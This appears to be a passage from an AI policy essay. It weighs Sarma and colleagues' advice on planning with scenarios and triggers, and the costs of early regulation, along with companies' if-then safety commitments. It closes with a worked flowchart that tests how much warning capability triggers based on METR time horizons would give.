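Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to choose a date to plan around. They compare this to how military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and its consequences would be severe.

Their analysis of costs is more balanced than the usual argument for preparing early. If AI arrives before governments are ready, companies may deploy dangerous capabilities without safeguards and regulators may have to improvise. But early action has costs too:

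- Compliance can be easier for large companies than for start-ups.
- Restrictions can hold back open-source developers and concentrate power in a few laboratories.
- Badly designed rules can obstruct defensive uses of AI or discourage research, and nobody can count the discoveries that researchers never made.

Sarma and colleagues think people tend to underrate these costs because they are spread out and slow to appear. They add that people can use the danger of catastrophe to justify almost any amount of spending on precautions.

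Scenarios, flowcharts and plans tied to triggers are meant to avoid the dilemma over publishing a forecast by favouring actions that are useful whenever AI arrives. For example, training people to evaluate AI systems will benefit a government whether powerful AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. This is good advice for evaluation, but it doesn't settle the most contested measures. Strict safety requirements may be very valuable if powerful AI is close and expensive if it is decades away. Sarma and colleagues classify such requirements as dependent on the timeline, so a government considering them still needs some estimate of how likely powerful AI is to arrive soon.

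Two suggested triggers for reassessing plans that assume a late date are AI completing software engineering projects of several weeks on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Both triggers would need tighter definitions. A project lasting several weeks could mean 80 hours of skilled work or 300, and if the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, it would reach the second almost eight months after the first. "More than half of AI research" could refer to tasks, working hours or progress. If AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, which is the simplest assumption, automating half the hours doubles the speed of research. On that assumption, the 1.7x speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated in November 2026 would correspond to automating 41% of the hours, so people may soon disagree about whether this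 trigger has been met.

AI companies hold most of the evidence that would settle that argument. Sarma and colleagues want the companies to develop standard measures of how much research they have automated, because outsiders would otherwise have to infer it from indirect signs. They recognise that a company may not want to publish its figures while its competitors keep theirs private.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional examinations and reached the top of benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, experts disagree about their significance once AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances. They would therefore use indicators to guide continuing assessment without committing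 anyone to a particular response.

Plans tied to triggers need lead time. If a government needs six months to decide on a response and 18 months to carry it out, the signal has to come two years before the danger. Sarma and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their advice on jobs. They would use observed unemployment and wages to decide when to expand support for workers, but they note that legislators and officials need years to set up the retraining and insurance systems, so these have to exist before the signal appears.

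Lead times also cast doubt on their claim that whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2030 is "a distinction of limited operational consequence". If a government started a three-year project in early 2026, the arrival date would determine whether the project finished in time.

### Commitments by AI companies

Several AI companies' safety frameworks use a similar idea, often called if-then commitments. If a model shows a particular dangerous capability, the company must apply stronger protections. Sarma and colleagues support tying security measures to capabilities. A model that can help design dangerous pathogens is a concern as soon as it exists, even if the company hasn't released it.

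Two early cases suggest that companies will sometimes act before they are certain. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections that its policy required for models that could significantly help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company said it had not established that the model was this capable, but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks when it launched ChatGPT agent two months later.

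Acting when danger can't be ruled out gives more warning than waiting for proof. But these were relatively easy tests of the commitments, because both companies could add safeguards and still release their products. A commitment to stop development would be much harder to keep. A company usually judges for itself whether its model has reached the threshold, and it can rewrite its framework.

### A worked flowchart

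The following flowchart is an illustration, with invented thresholds and lead times. A government agency wants three protections in place before AI can complete software projects that would take a skilled person a year, or about 2,000 working hours. Every three months it checks the longest task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, using METR's time horizon, and follows these rules:

- Below 8 hours, keep monitoring.
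- At 8 hours, start recruiting and training people to test AI models, which takes 12 months.
- At 40 hours, start work on a law giving the government emergency powers over AI development, which takes 18 months.
- At 160 hours, start placing inspectors in the leading companies, which takes three months.

Each trigger gives a warning time that depends on how fast the horizon grows. If S is the horizon at the signal, E is the horizon at the event, and d is the doubling time, then

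warning time = d × log₂(E / S)

For the law, E / S is 2,000 / 40, or 50, which is about 5.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the agency has about 23 months. It needs 21, because up to three months may pass before its next check and the law then takes 18.

The table compares the time each action needs with the warning time under three assumptions about growth. Under the middle assumption, the first doubling after the horizon reaches 8 hours takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

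| Action | Months needed | Warning if doubling takes 4 months | Warning if doubling speeds up | Warning if doubling takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train testers | 15 | 32 | 23 | 16 |
| Pass the law | 21 | 23 | 14 | 11 |
| Place inspectors | 6 | 15 | 8 | 7 |

The trigger for the law works only if growth stays at its current pace. If doubling speeds up, the law comes seven months late, or ten months late if the doubling time is two months. The agency could therefore fail even if it observed the signal perfectly and followed its own rules exactly.

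The agency could set the trigger lower, but the right level also depends on the growth rate. If the horizon doubles every four months, the agency can wait until it reaches about 53 hours, but if the doubling time is two months, the agency must start at 1.4 hours. The horizon had already reached three hours by April 2026, so in the two-month case the agency should have started before then.

A flowchart therefore can't fully replace a timing estimate. The agency still needs to estimate how quickly the horizon will grow over the next two or three years, and especially the chance that it will grow much faster than the recent trend. It doesn't need a median year for transformative AI. Forecasting the horizon's growth is easier than answering Cotra's question because METR can measure the recent trend, but the AI Futures Project's forecasters still found it hard in November 2026.

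The agency also has to guess at what horizon the danger begins. Suppose the capability it fears arrives at a horizon of 160 hours instead of 2,000. At four months per doubling, that leaves only eight months' warning for the law and none for the inspectors. Such guesses can change quickly, as Kokotajlo's did when he revised the horizon needed for an Automated Coder.

Starting work on the law immediately would avoid the problem but might waste the effort. Whether to start now depends on the funder's cost-benefit test, applied to the chance that waiting would make the law late.

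The agency has much more control over the lead time than over the growth of AI. If it drafts the law and consults the companies now, and waits for the trigger only to start the final six months of legislative work, it needs nine months' warning instead of 21. The 40-hour trigger then gives enough time in all three columns of the table.
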